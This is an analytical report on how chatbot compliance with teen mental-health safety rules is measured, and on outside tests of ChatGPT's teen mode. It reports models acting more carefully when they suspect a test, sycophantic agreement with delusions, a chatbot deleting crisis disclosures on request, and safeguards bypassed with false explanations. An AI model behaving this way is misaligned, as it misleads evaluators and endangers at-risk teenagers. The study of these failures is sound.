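OpenAI tries to limit these harms. Parents cannot see their child's conversations by default, and OpenAI says it will share only the information that parents or emergency responders need to protect the teenager. This protects privacy, but a frightened parent may not learn enough to know what to do. In August 2025 the company was also exploring whether to let teenagers name a trusted emergency contact, with their parents' oversight. This would help a teenager who trusts her aunt more than her mother, but it would be less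 useful to one whose abusive father had to approve the choice.

Therapists who treat teenagers face the same conflict. They usually keep a patient's secrets, explain the exceptions at the first appointment and tell a parent when there is serious danger, if possible after discussing it with the patient. Before a teenager confides in it, a chatbot could likewise state plainly when it may alert someone. It could also ask whether home is safe and pass the answer to the human reviewer, who could contact emergency services or another adult instead of a parent. But if the police are involved, armed officers at the door can make a crisis worse.

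When a minor's life is in immediate danger, the reasons to send an alert outweigh the reasons not to, because the minor can recover from a breach of trust but not from death. The case for alerts is weaker for less urgent problems, such as a low mood or an old injury, where there is time to persuade the minor to tell someone. Alerts also help only if they arrive, and in October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute reported that many did not.

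Teenagers may become less willing to accept self-harm alerts if companies also use alerts for discipline. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI decided in July 2026 to notify linked parents when a teenager breaks its policies on violence. Parents have good reason to want this information, but a teenager who has seen a friend lose his account and get into trouble at home may assume that an alert about self-harm is a punishment too.

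## Why compliance is hard to measure

To learn how often ChatGPT breaks the bans, OpenAI has to find the conversations in which a user may be at risk and then judge the replies. It can make mistakes at either step. Because such conversations are rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases.

### How common risky conversations are

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed certain signs of distress in a given week.

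| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the technology newsletter Platformer put the first group at 560,000 people. The second group comes to about 1.2 million.

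OpenAI used software to flag conversations that matched the signs described in its taxonomies, so the results depend on how the taxonomies define those signs. For suicide, it counted only users who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, but its count of messages also included those that only hinted at suicide or expressed suicidal thoughts without a plan. Applying the broader standard to users would probably have raised the 0.15% for the same conversations. The mental health taxonomy includes isolated delusions, but the 0.07% covers only possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania, so it might leave out a girl who calmly believes that her teachers send her coded messages.

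Someone who is suicidal for a few days in March appears in only one weekly figure, so the share of users affected over a year is probably much higher than the share in any one week. The three groups also overlap, so adding their figures together would count some users more than once.

None of these estimates is specific to teenagers. OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use on 7 October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. News accounts of the report give no estimate of how many showed signs of self-harm, delusions or mania. The low average is also a poor guide to the heaviest users. If the leaked figure of about 100 million under-18s a week is right, 2% of them would be two million people.

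凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a break reminder paused or stopped within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that its measures work, but many of these teenagers would have stopped in that time anyway. To know how many, OpenAI would need a comparison group that saw no reminders.

### Finding rare cases

If 1,000 of a service's 1,000,000 conversations carry a real risk, and its classifier catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag 900 risky conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. Only about 8% of the flagged conversations will be real cases. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

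If the company published the flagged share as its estimate, it would report 1.09%, nearly 11 times the true 0.1%. It can correct the figure if it knows how often the classifier errs:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is 1,000 risky conversations per million. But the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in either has a large effect on the result. If the company assumes a false-alarm rate of 1%, it will estimate 439 risky conversations per million when the real rate is 0.95%, and 1,561 when it is 1.05%. A slight change to a definition can shift the false-alarm rate by that much, which is why OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially.

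People can remove the false alarms by reading the flagged conversations, but there are a great many to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny OpenAI team that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

These readers would also never see the 100 risky conversations that the classifier missed. The chatbot may do worse in those, because both the classifier and the model can miss a vague hint. Suppose the chatbot breaks the rule in 0.5% of the 900 detected conversations and in 5.5% of the 100 missed ones. The true violation rate is 1%, but a company that reads only flagged conversations will measure 0.5%.

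Searching the unflagged conversations at random would be slow because only about one in 9,900 is risky. A better method is to run a second classifier that works differently, such as one that reads a month of messages together, and review the conversations that only it flags. This still misses risky conversations that neither classifier flags.

### How many conversations to read

If 1,000 in every million conversations are risky and the chatbot breaks the rule in 1% of those, there are 10 violations per million conversations. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) arrives at a similar number for Claude 3 Haiku, an old model. In one test, the model failed to refuse 2.2% of prompts about self-harm, and such prompts make up about 0.05% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. Multiplying the two gives 11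 per million. This estimate is rough because a reply that doesn't refuse may still be a good one.

Suppose an auditor wants to show by random sampling that no more than 10 conversations per million violate a ban. If the violation rate is p, the chance of finding no violations in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% for a rate of 10 per million and 300,000 conversations. An auditor who reads 300,000 conversations and finds no violations can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 10 per million. At two minutes per conversation, the reading would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

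Even then, a service that only just met the limit would almost always fail the check, because 300,000 conversations would contain three violations on average. To have an even chance of a sample with no violations, the service would need a true rate of about 2.3 violations per million conversations.

Sampling from the flagged conversations requires much less reading. About 300 risky conversations without a violation are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the chatbot fails in no more than 1% of the risky conversations the classifier can detect. Since 8% of flagged conversations are actually risky, the auditor would have to read about 3,600 to find that many. A company could publish this failure rate every month, together with its best estimate of how many risky conversations the classifier misses, so that readers know how much of the problem the rate covers.

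The company would also have to state whether it counts replies or conversations. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of breaking the rule, about 18% of conversations with 20 replies will contain at least one violation. The company could then report the same chatbot as 99% or 82% compliant.

The way failures were counted probably made a large difference to the results of *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots with simulated teenagers. The researchers created several versions of each scenario and counted a chatbot as failing a safety criterion if it failed in any of them. By this measure, 18 chatbots with no special instructions for teenagers failed 43.3% of the time on average. But when the researchers compared versions by whether the teenager accepted outside help, the failure rates were 19.9% when the teenager accepted and 23.7% when the teenager declined.

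### Errors in grading

Researchers and companies usually have a language model grade the replies, because there are too many for people to read. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 replies comply with the rule and 50 break it, and that the grader judges 90% of each group correctly. It passes 855 of the replies that comply and 5 of those that break the rule, so measured compliance is 86% instead of 95%. It also fails 140 replies, 95 of which comply.

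A grader that is right 90% of the time would give a perfect chatbot a score of only 90%. If true compliance rose from 95% to 99%, which would remove four fifths of the violations, the score would rise only from 86% to 89%. A company could estimate true compliance from the score, but only if it knew the grader's error rate precisely. Suppose true compliance was 95% and the company believed the grader was right 90% of the time when the true figure was 88%. It would calculate compliance of about 93% and overstate the number of violations by almost half.

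An automated grader can also make most of its mistakes in one direction. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports on an early version of the suicide-risk test that Bentley and colleagues later examined. The grader gave the chatbots its top rating, "Best Practice", 88% of the time, while clinicians did so 46% of the time. Bentley and colleagues found much better agreement with clinicians in the later version, between 0.76 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Checking a grader against clinicians and then revising it is the best remedy available, although a grader that does well on one chatbot's replies may do worse on another's.

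Yu and colleagues built a small test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers' mental health problems. Some of its prompts state a problem openly, while others only hint at it, present it as roleplay or reveal it over several messages. A language model graded the replies of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on qualities such as empathy and responsiveness. Its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items, but with so few items, the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from 59% to 88%. The model and the expert disagreed mostly when the expert saw a meaning beyond the explicit words. A grader with this weakness would be least reliable on veiled messages, which chatbots are supposed to notice under OpenAI's rule.

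Mock and colleagues ran a larger check, in which ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations, with three clinicians rating each conversation. The automated grader matched the clinicians' majority view on 91% of 612 judgments, but most of these were only about whether a criterion applied to the conversation, such as whether self-harm had come up. For the 58 judgments about the quality of a reply, agreement was 0.66, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Statisticians often treat anything below 0.67 as too unreliable to support conclusions.

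For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues used a grader that had matched human judgments 77.9% of the time. That is accurate enough to show that GPT-5.4 contributed to delusions far less often than the chatbots in the original logs, but it would not be enough to distinguish a model that fails in 1% of replies from one that fails in 2%.

### Disagreement among clinicians

All of these checks use clinicians' judgment as the standard, but clinicians often disagree about what a good reply is. The 71% to 77% agreement in OpenAI's reviews is less impressive than it sounds, because two people guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would agree half the time. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* reports lower agreement when clinicians had more answers to choose from. They agreed 48% of the time on whether the chatbot had detected a risk and 36% on whether it had responded appropriately.

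Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, looked for the reasons. Three psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and then rated the same 360 replies on eight qualities, including empathy and potential harm. The researchers measured how much of the variation in the ratings came from real differences between the replies. On this scale 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The psychiatrists' scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about replies to suicidal, self-harming or psychotic users. (A narrow range of replies can also produce low scores like these, since there is less real difference to detect.)

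The psychiatrists disagreed in consistent ways. One wanted the chatbot to say explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the replies 2 out of 5 for respecting the chatbot's limits. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4. Averaging those scores gives a 3, which neither psychiatrist thinks is right. Hiring more psychiatrists would not solve this, because the average would depend on how many the company hired who held each view.

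Jafari and colleagues recommend that developers preserve such disagreements instead of averaging them. A company could report two violation rates for the bans, one counting replies that every clinician considers a violation and the other counting replies that at least one does. The gap would show how much of the result depends on opinion. The company could also ask clinicians narrower questions, such as whether a reply gave practical help with self-harm, but no one can reduce the rule on indirect signs to a simple factual question. The company must still decide which view to train the model on.

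### From test scores to teenagers

A chatbot's test score does not show how many teenagers receive bad replies. Yu and colleagues estimated this from outside the companies. They multiplied the number of American teenagers who seek mental health advice from AI (about 5.4 million) by an assumed number of conversations a month, each chatbot's share of users and the frequency of each mental health problem, then applied the failure rates from their test. They estimate that ChatGPT's replies show too little empathy or understanding in about 100,000 (4.2%) of its monthly conversations with American teenagers about non-suicidal self-injury.

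The estimate indicates the possible scale, but each factor in it is uncertain. If teenagers have half as many conversations as assumed, the estimate falls from 100,000 to 50,000. The frequency of each problem comes from a national survey of teenagers' risk behavior, but a teenager who injures herself may never mention it to a chatbot.

The same method also gave GPT-5.6 Sol about 14 times the potential harm of Claude Sonnet 5 in conversations about suicide attempts, although both models gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time. The gap comes mainly from the number of teenagers who use each service, since the researchers assumed a 59% share for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. A regulator might reasonably look at ChatGPT first for this reason, but the ratio doesn't help a parent choose between the two.

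### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 68% evaluate the reply to a single message. These tests cannot detect a chatbot that gradually starts agreeing with a delusion or keeps an elated boy awake.

Mock and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They ran each conversation to a certain point, copied it and continued the copies with different replies from the simulated teenager. In one copy she might accept the chatbot's refusal, and in another she might put emotional pressure on it. Because the copies were identical up to that point, any difference in results came from her behavior or chance. When the chatbots had no special instructions for teenagers, pressure raised the rate at which they offered a mental health diagnosis by 11.8 percentage points. A test that stopped at the first refusal would not have detected this increase.

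The test conversations had at most 20 exchanges, and a teenager who writes every evening could exceed that in two days. The method also works only if the chatbot sets a limit, because it measures whether that limit holds. A chatbot that never refuses anything would be excluded from the comparison.

Researchers can test models on much longer conversations by replaying real ones, as Moore and colleagues did in *DelusionEval*. But the user cannot react to the model being tested. If a better reply would have calmed an angry user, the replay still continues with his next angry message. The model also has to continue from the original chatbot's replies, which it might never have written.

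### Simulated teenagers

In these tests, a language model writes the teenager's part. Mock and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Terra after four clinicians rated sample conversations. The clinicians rated Terra's teenagers "very realistic" in seven of the 12 ratings and "mostly realistic" in the other five. Clinicians also wrote the scenarios, and a second clinician reviewed each one.

No teenager checked whether the messages sounded right. The clinicians knew that the conversations were simulated, and clinicians mostly meet teenagers who have already reached a clinic. A simulated teenager works through a list of facts to reveal and stays until the end, while a real one may joke, change the subject, paste in song lyrics or leave after the second reply. Simulation can make a chatbot look safer than it is if the hints are clearer than real ones, or more dangerous than it is if the simulated user is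 unusually persistent. Such persistence may explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated and live results.

Teenagers, preferably including some who have been through a crisis, could review the invented messages and point out phrases that nobody their age would use. But reading the messages could distress them, and those who are well enough to take part may write differently from those who are not. Yu and colleagues recommend comparing invented prompts with samples of real use. For teenagers, this would require real conversations from users whose ages are known, and the companies hold nearly all of those.

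### Models that recognize tests

Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a conversation looks like a test. If a model is more careful in those conversations, its score will overstate how well it complies in ordinary use.

Test conversations can contain unintended clues that they are tests. Moore and colleagues used software to replace the real names in *DelusionEval* with invented ones, to protect the people in the conversations. The software sometimes inserted a full name with a professional title, which looks odd in a casual chat, and the researchers acknowledge that this could reveal the test. A simulated teenager who develops a textbook set of symptoms over 20 orderly messages could reveal the test just as easily.

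Developers can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test and discard the affected conversations. Outsiders often can't, because many chatbots don't show them that reasoning. Of the 18 chatbots that Mock and colleagues tested, nine returned their own reasoning, five returned only a summary written by the provider, and four returned none. A model may also recognize a test without writing anything about it.

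The best remedy is probably for a company to replay recent real conversations to a new model before release, with the same system prompt and memory as in the app. The material would look like ordinary use because it came from real users. As with any replay, though, the user can't respond to the new model. The method also requires users' private messages, and removing names to protect them could introduce new clues that the conversation is a test.

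### Frequent updates

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in August 2026 and GPT-6 in September. A careful study with clinicians can take longer than the gap between those releases, so it may describe a model that most teenagers no longer use. Jafari and colleagues found that how much psychiatrists disagreed, and about which qualities, depended on which model had written the replies. Researchers may therefore need to recheck a grader for each new model.

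Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version, date, settings, system prompt and grader, so that others can repeat a test. Testers can then run it again after every update. The Youth AI Safety Institute, for example, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. But if a test stays the same for long, developers may train on it, either deliberately or because its questions have spread across the internet. Keeping some questions secret reduces this risk, but then outsiders can't judge whether those questions are fair.

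The measuring tools also change. Mock and colleagues graded replies with Claude Sonnet 5.5, but that model refused to read the chatbots' reasoning, so they had to use the older Claude Sonnet 5 for that part. OpenAI has warned that its later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones because its tools keep changing. It could grade the same conversations with both the old and new tools and publish both results, so that readers would know how much of a change came from the chatbot rather than the tools.

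### Private logs

Most of these remedies require real conversations, which only the company can see. Outsiders can test the model through its programming interface, but Moore and colleagues warn that such tests may underestimate the problem because they leave out the app's instructions and its memory of earlier chats.

Users can donate their logs, but Moore and colleagues collected only 19 usable ones in about four months for their study of delusional conversations. They excluded eight logs that were not in English and others that were hard to read or showed no delusions. People who donate have usually concluded that the chatbot harmed them, so someone who still believes in the delusion is unlikely to donate. Collecting logs from minors would be harder still, because researchers would normally need a parent's consent, and a teenager may have confided in the chatbot to avoid telling a parent.

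A company can also work with outside researchers, as OpenAI did with the MIT Media Lab in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Such a partnership can study far more conversations than donors could supply, but the company chooses the researchers and can decline questions it does not like.

Publishing anonymized logs would let anyone check the results. For *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues released short excerpts under an agreement on how others may use them, after eight researchers had removed identifying details by hand. They did not release the longer histories because they could not reliably anonymize them. A month of a teenager's messages may identify her through her school, friends and dog even if every name is removed, so the conversations in which harm builds up slowly are the hardest to share.

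The most promising compromise is for companies to run a labelling tool on chat logs on their own servers and release only the counts. They could use the one Moore and colleagues have published, or a similar one designed for the bans. No outsider would read a teenager's messages, and different companies could use the same definitions. The tool makes mistakes, but it agreed with the researchers almost as closely as they agreed with one another (0.57 versus 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Outsiders would still have to trust that a company had run the tool on all the relevant conversations, unless an independent auditor could check inside its systems.

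## What outside tests have found

Outsiders cannot read teenagers' private conversations, but they can open accounts, pose as teenagers and record the replies. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the most detailed public test of OpenAI's teen mode. The Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it could offer a safe version. The results are more mixed than the rating suggests, since ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm, but it often failed to direct users to professional help, and its alerts rarely reached parents.

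### How the Institute tested teen mode

The Institute began testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts on 13 July 2026, five weeks before OpenAI announced teen mode. From 25 August to 28 September, its testers sent the same prompts again from accounts that had the new mode. They sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after.

Of the different prompts used, 390 concerned mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that replies to 201 of these should include a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific medical or mental health professional, or a general medical resource. Testers then checked each reply for such a resource and for advice to talk to a trusted adult.

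The Institute pays particular attention to five "Red Lines", harms that can be extreme and irreversible:

- facilitating suicide or self-harm
- facilitating the sexual exploitation of minors
- facilitating access to dangerous substances
- reinforcing beliefs that reflect impaired reality, as in psychosis and mania
- facilitating disordered eating

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* sets a minimum score of 95% for detecting clear crisis disclosures. A chatbot could miss about ten of the 201 prompts and still reach that score. The Institute puts catching real cases ahead of avoiding false alarms because a miss can be fatal. The overall rating combines the severity of each harm with its likelihood rather than averaging results, and a severe harm makes a product unacceptable unless the harm is unlikely. A chatbot can therefore answer most prompts well and still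 get the worst rating.

The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from companies whose products it tests. It lists Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among its funders, along with several philanthropists. A CNN story carried by KRDO put its starting budget at $20 million a year. The Institute says that it alone controls its research. Money from OpenAI's foundation would be a reason to rate ChatGPT leniently, so it does not explain the harsh rating. Anthropic's funding is a greater concern when the Institute compares chatbots, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI.

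### Crisis referrals

After the launch, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in 74% of its replies to the 201 prompts.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
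| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The one-in-four figure does not count trusted adults as a crisis resource. OpenAI's Under-18 Principles treat them as a proper source of help, and 94% of the replies after the launch recommended one, so many of the replies the Institute counted as misses did respond to the danger. The Institute still has good reason to ask for more, because some teenagers have no adult they can trust and others need an ambulance.

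The results differ a good deal by condition.

| Condition | Replies naming a hotline, before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

ChatGPT fell below 95% on three of the five Red Lines: self-harm, impaired reality and disordered eating. On suicide and self-harm, 88% of replies offered at least one crisis resource both before and after the launch. In OpenAI's own test for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% on self-harm. Both figures may be right, because OpenAI counted replies that did not violate its policies, and a reply can comply without giving a hotline or recommending a doctor.

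The fall to 0% on mania is less serious than it sounds. In OpenAI's own example of a good reply to a manic user, the chatbot suggests resting and talking to a professional or a loved one, but doesn't give a hotline. A teenager who has stopped sleeping probably needs a doctor more than a crisis line. The fall on psychosis is more worrying, because OpenAI's approved reply to the frightened user in the newscaster example does include crisis contacts.

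These scores count referrals, so they don't measure how often ChatGPT agreed with a delusion or encouraged a manic user's excitement. In one of the Institute's few examples of such responses, a tester described more and more coincidences that felt personally significant, and ChatGPT ended its reply by inviting the user to keep talking to it about them. In another, a tester described hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, then took it all back and asked for secrecy. ChatGPT still recommended talking to an adult, but it deleted the disclosures from its memory. A real teenager's next conversation might then have started with no record of the warning signs.

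In another conversation about psychosis, OpenAI's app interrupted to ask the user which of two replies was better. This was a bad time to ask, because someone who is losing touch with reality may well prefer the reply that agrees with their delusion, and training on such choices is one way chatbots become sycophantic.

ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Before it, almost every reply to the 201 prompts contained a question, often to check whether the user was in immediate physical danger. Afterwards, only 13% did. This is a loss, because a clinician would ask such questions to find out how urgent the situation was. Replies also became about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level on matching prompts rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

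OpenAI disputes the finding on referrals. It says its larger-scale data show that ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to users under 18 during the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). That does not refute the Institute's results, because the number could have risen if more teenagers used ChatGPT when school started, or if it displayed hotlines to teenagers who did not need them. In the Institute's test, ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the experts judged that none of the prompts needed one. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish the share of risky conversations in which a teenager received a referral, before and after the launch.

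### Refusals and friendship

ChatGPT did best on the clearest part of the self-harm ban. The Institute found that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Institute's clinical reviewers considered much of the advice sound, and better in some areas than before the launch. In one series of messages about an eating disorder, ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie count or help her hide her behavior from her mother. It identified near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat as danger signs, and repeatedly advised her to tell her mother and see a pediatrician.

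ChatGPT refused all romantic and sexual roleplay that testers requested openly, but it was less consistent about violence and self-harm. When a tester asked for a scene in which a woman threatens to harm herself, ChatGPT declined to play the woman but narrated the scene from another character's point of view. The Under-18 Principles forbid immersive roleplay about self-harm, so the reply violated them even though it began with a refusal.

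Teen mode made little difference to how much ChatGPT sounded like a friend. The Institute sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and similar subjects from accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the launch. Most replies were functionally identical. When told that the user's friends thought the user talked to it too much, ChatGPT answered, "You don't have to stop talking to me." NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) quotes Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who did not take part in the research, calling such humanlike language "not OK for kids".

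The testers did not try the settings for style and tone. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*, teenagers can make the chatbot friendlier, warmer and more enthusiastic. Those who do may get even more of this language than the test recorded.

### Parental alerts

To find out what triggers a parental alert, the Institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account before any conversation began. Testers played four teenagers, one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. They disclosed the problem explicitly within the first few messages and continued for a few minutes to an hour. Some testers reworded requests that ChatGPT had refused to make them seem innocent. No alert arrived, either within OpenAI's one-hour target or later.

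The Institute received four alerts in its wider testing, all on accounts it had used for weeks. Before the launch, two alerts arrived on an account for a 13-year-old, one three hours and the other three days after the first crisis-level message. Two more arrived on another account after the launch, each within an hour of testing on the subject. Neither included the time of the conversation. ChatGPT sent no further alerts while the testers kept writing about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

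OpenAI's main objection is that many of the new accounts were not ready. As quoted in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company said that "the bulk of their testing may have begun and concluded" before parental controls were active. It told the Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The Institute checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writes that the alerts also failed "well beyond that window". (Fowler works for the Institute.)

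This objection weakens the result, because an account that could not yet send an alert does not show whether the detection works. If 12 accounts had been able to send alerts and none did, the Institute could say with 95% confidence that such conversations trigger an alert at most about 22% of the time. With only four such accounts, the limit would be about 53%. The alerts would be unreliable in either case, but the Institute should publish how many accounts were able to send them.

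The Institute inferred from the four alerts it received that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations rather than on the severity of one message. OpenAI's explanation casts doubt on this too, because the accounts that produced alerts had also existed for much longer. To separate the two explanations, testers could link a new account, use it only for homework for a week and then disclose a crisis. A prompt alert would show that a history of sensitive conversations is not necessary.

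The linking delay does not explain why accounts linked for longer than three hours sent no alert, or why one alert took three days. The delay is also a problem because a mother who links the accounts at ten in the evening, worried about her son, may get no warning about what he writes at eleven. OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after reviewing the Institute's draft. The page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, now says that alerts may take "up to a few hours" to become available and are not real-time monitoring.

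Faster alerts are possible. The Institute reports that in its tests of mental health apps for teenagers, explicit disclosures of the same kind led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. OpenAI would need far more reviewers to match this because ChatGPT has so many users.

### Accounts registered as adults

The Institute also opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and used them as young teenagers would. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours. They wrote about middle-school homework, puberty and needing lifts from their parents, and some eventually said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT sometimes repeated this age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to teen mode.

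According to Fried, OpenAI responded that age prediction deliberately uses several signals and can take up to two weeks. The company says users get some extra content protections in the meantime, though weaker ones than in teen mode. The Institute saw no change in the safeguards.

A seven-day test cannot show that an account would never switch, because the system may need 14 days. The testers were also adults imitating teenagers, and their habits may have differed from those in the real accounts the software learned from. But OpenAI's answer confirms the more important finding, that a child can tell ChatGPT she is 13 without being moved to teen mode right away. The answer is also hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it defaults to the under-18 experience when it lacks confidence about someone's age.

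A single message may not be reliable evidence of a user's age, because an adult may be quoting a child or writing a story, and teenagers' classmates could play tricks on shared computers. OpenAI could still switch an account to teen mode temporarily after the user repeatedly and plainly says they are 13, and let adults correct the mistake by verifying their age.

### Why the comparison before and after is useful

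The Institute tested ChatGPT twice with the same prompts and scoring, which makes the 74% referral rate easier to interpret. Unusually hard prompts or strict testers could distort a single score, but they would lower both scores and so affect the comparison much less. Without the earlier results as a baseline, nobody outside OpenAI would know that replies named hotlines more often before teen mode.

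But the differences may have had causes other than teen mode. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 during the first round of testing and GPT-6 in September, and the Institute acknowledges that any change in the underlying model could have affected its results. The testers may also have become stricter or more lenient between the rounds. The Institute did not measure how closely testers agreed, so nobody can rule this out.

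The Institute could have used adult accounts as a comparison group by sending the 201 prompts from them in both rounds. If the share of replies with a hotline had also fallen by ten percentage points on adult accounts, a change in the model would be the more likely explanation, whereas a fall only on teenage accounts would make teen mode the most likely cause.

Some of the changes may also be due to chance, since a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Referrals overall fell from 77% to 74%, a difference of about six of the 201 prompts, which is well within ordinary variation. Mentions of hotlines fell from 33% to 23%, or about 20 prompts, which is less likely to be due to chance. The evidence therefore suggests that ChatGPT named hotlines less often after the launch, but it does not show that referrals overall became less common.

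### Earlier tests and other chatbots

Tests from 2025 now mainly show how chatbots used to behave. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a study of ChatGPT based on three invented 13-year-olds. CommBox's *Fake friend*, a summary of the study, reports that 638 of 1,200 replies (53%) were harmful. The researchers obtained these replies through OpenAI's programming interface rather than from teenage accounts. ChatGPT recommended crisis lines in the conversations they described, but Education Week (2025) reports that the researchers easily got past its safeguards with a false explanation. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT also wrote a suicide letter to an invented child's parents.

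The Institute's 2026 testers found that ChatGPT generally refused this kind of help. Their prompts and scoring differed from the earlier study's, so the two results do not show how much ChatGPT improved. The results are still consistent with Transluce's finding that newer models encourage suicide much less often.

Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (November 2025) comes closest to a comparison between companies. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions, including mania and psychosis. They used teenage accounts for all except Claude, which is only for adults. The chatbots often replied suitably to a single clear message, but in longer conversations they missed symptoms that appeared gradually, became distracted by side issues and offered general advice when the user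 needed urgent care. Common Sense Media rated using any of the four for mental health support an unacceptable risk for teenagers.

The October 2026 assessment retested only one of those four, ChatGPT. The 2025 findings on Claude and Gemini come from tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced both, so these findings are little help in judging which chatbot is safest for a teenager today.

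Common Sense Media's ratings are a poor guide to progress. The organization rated ChatGPT a moderate risk in August 2025, according to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. It raised the rating to high in October 2025, and a year later the Institute rated ChatGPT unacceptable. Over the same period, ChatGPT got better at refusing to help with self-harm. The ratings probably got worse because the tests got harder. The Institute added tests for severe harms and longer crisis conversations, and it warns that its old and new assessments do not directly measure how the product changed.

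Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* listed risk ratings of moderate for Claude, high for Google's Gemini product for schools and unacceptable for Grok in May 2026. Torney (2025), who runs AI programs at Common Sense Media, had testified to the US Senate that Meta AI also posed unacceptable risks. These ratings can't be read as a ranking of the companies because the products had different purposes and age limits.

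Character.AI is even harder to compare. KPUG reports that in 2025 Common Sense Media considered ChatGPT relatively safer than chatbots designed to play realistic characters or romantic partners. But Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to minors that November. Testers using a teenage account would now mostly learn whether the company enforces this, and they would need an adult account to test its characters.

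Studies with simulated teenagers allow fairer comparisons between chatbots. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock and colleagues had a language model play the teenager, so they could put the same situations to every chatbot. An adult tester cannot write hundreds of conversations in exactly the same way. But a tester with an ordinary account can observe alerts, age prediction and interruptions by the app, which would not show up in a test of the model alone.

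The failure rates in *SAFE-Teen* do not show whether the chatbots it tested did better or worse than ChatGPT for Teens, because Mock and colleagues counted failures differently and judged replies on many things besides referrals.

### What tests on invented accounts can prove

A test of this kind can prove that a failure is possible without a larger sample. For example, ChatGPT left accounts in adult mode even after testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13. The test can also show how often a failure occurs on the chosen prompts, as long as readers know how the testers chose them and what they counted.

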